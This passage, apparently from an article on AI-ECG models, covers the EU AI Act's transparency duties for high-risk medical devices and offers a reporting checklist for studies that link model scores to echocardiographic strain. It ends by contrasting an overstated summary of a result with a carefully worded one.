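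The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, classifies AI medical devices as high-risk if they need outside certification. Their makers must give users enough information to interpret the output and use it appropriately, including the system's accuracy, its limitations and, where appropriate, its performance in specific groups. People who oversee the system must also be able to stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it. Under the original text, these duties apply to medical devices from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay.

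A trait profile could help users interpret an AI-ECG score if the instructions also gave the range of strain values at a given score. Without that range, the profile might encourage the over-reliance that the AI Act warns about. Neither the Act nor the FDA's guidance specifically calls for a trait profile.

### A reporting checklist

Readers can judge a trait profile only if the paper reports how it was produced. The items below cover the choices that can change the result or its meaning.

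| Item | What to report |
|---|---|
| Training label | Exact codes, cut-offs and time windows; whether any input to the label is biologically or clinically related to the ultrasound measures; whether the study includes patients from the training data |
| Pairing interval | The longest and average gap, which examination came first, and how the researchers chose one pair per patient |
| Missingness | The number of patients with each measure, how they differ from those without it, and the main comparisons repeated in patients who have both measures |
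| All correlations | Every measure examined, including those near zero, with confidence intervals, curves and the spread of scores |
| Adjustments | Results before and after each set of variables, with a reason for each variable, and separate results with heart rate |
| Comparators | The same profile for age, heart rate and QRS duration combined, for NT-proBNP where available, and for an AI-ECG model of another condition |
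| Replication | Which measures a second hospital could test, which it could not, and whether scores shifted at the same ultrasound value |
| Wording | "Associated with" or "correlates with" for the group studied; "detects", "explains" or "validated" only if a separate test supports the word |

The last item is the easiest to get wrong, because one short verb can turn a correlation into a claim about mechanism. An overstated summary of the Akershus result might read:

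> The AI model detects weak heart muscle from the ECG, so a high score shows that a patient's strain is impaired.

A correct version is longer:

Among 2,899 hospital patients with a recorded global longitudinal strain (GLS) and an ECG within three days of the echocardiogram, higher scores were associated with weaker strain (ρ = 0.57, 95% interval 0.54 to 0.59; 0.51 after adjustment for age and sex). Some association was expected because NT-proBNP contributed to the training label. The association does not establish an individual patient's strain or explain that patient's score.
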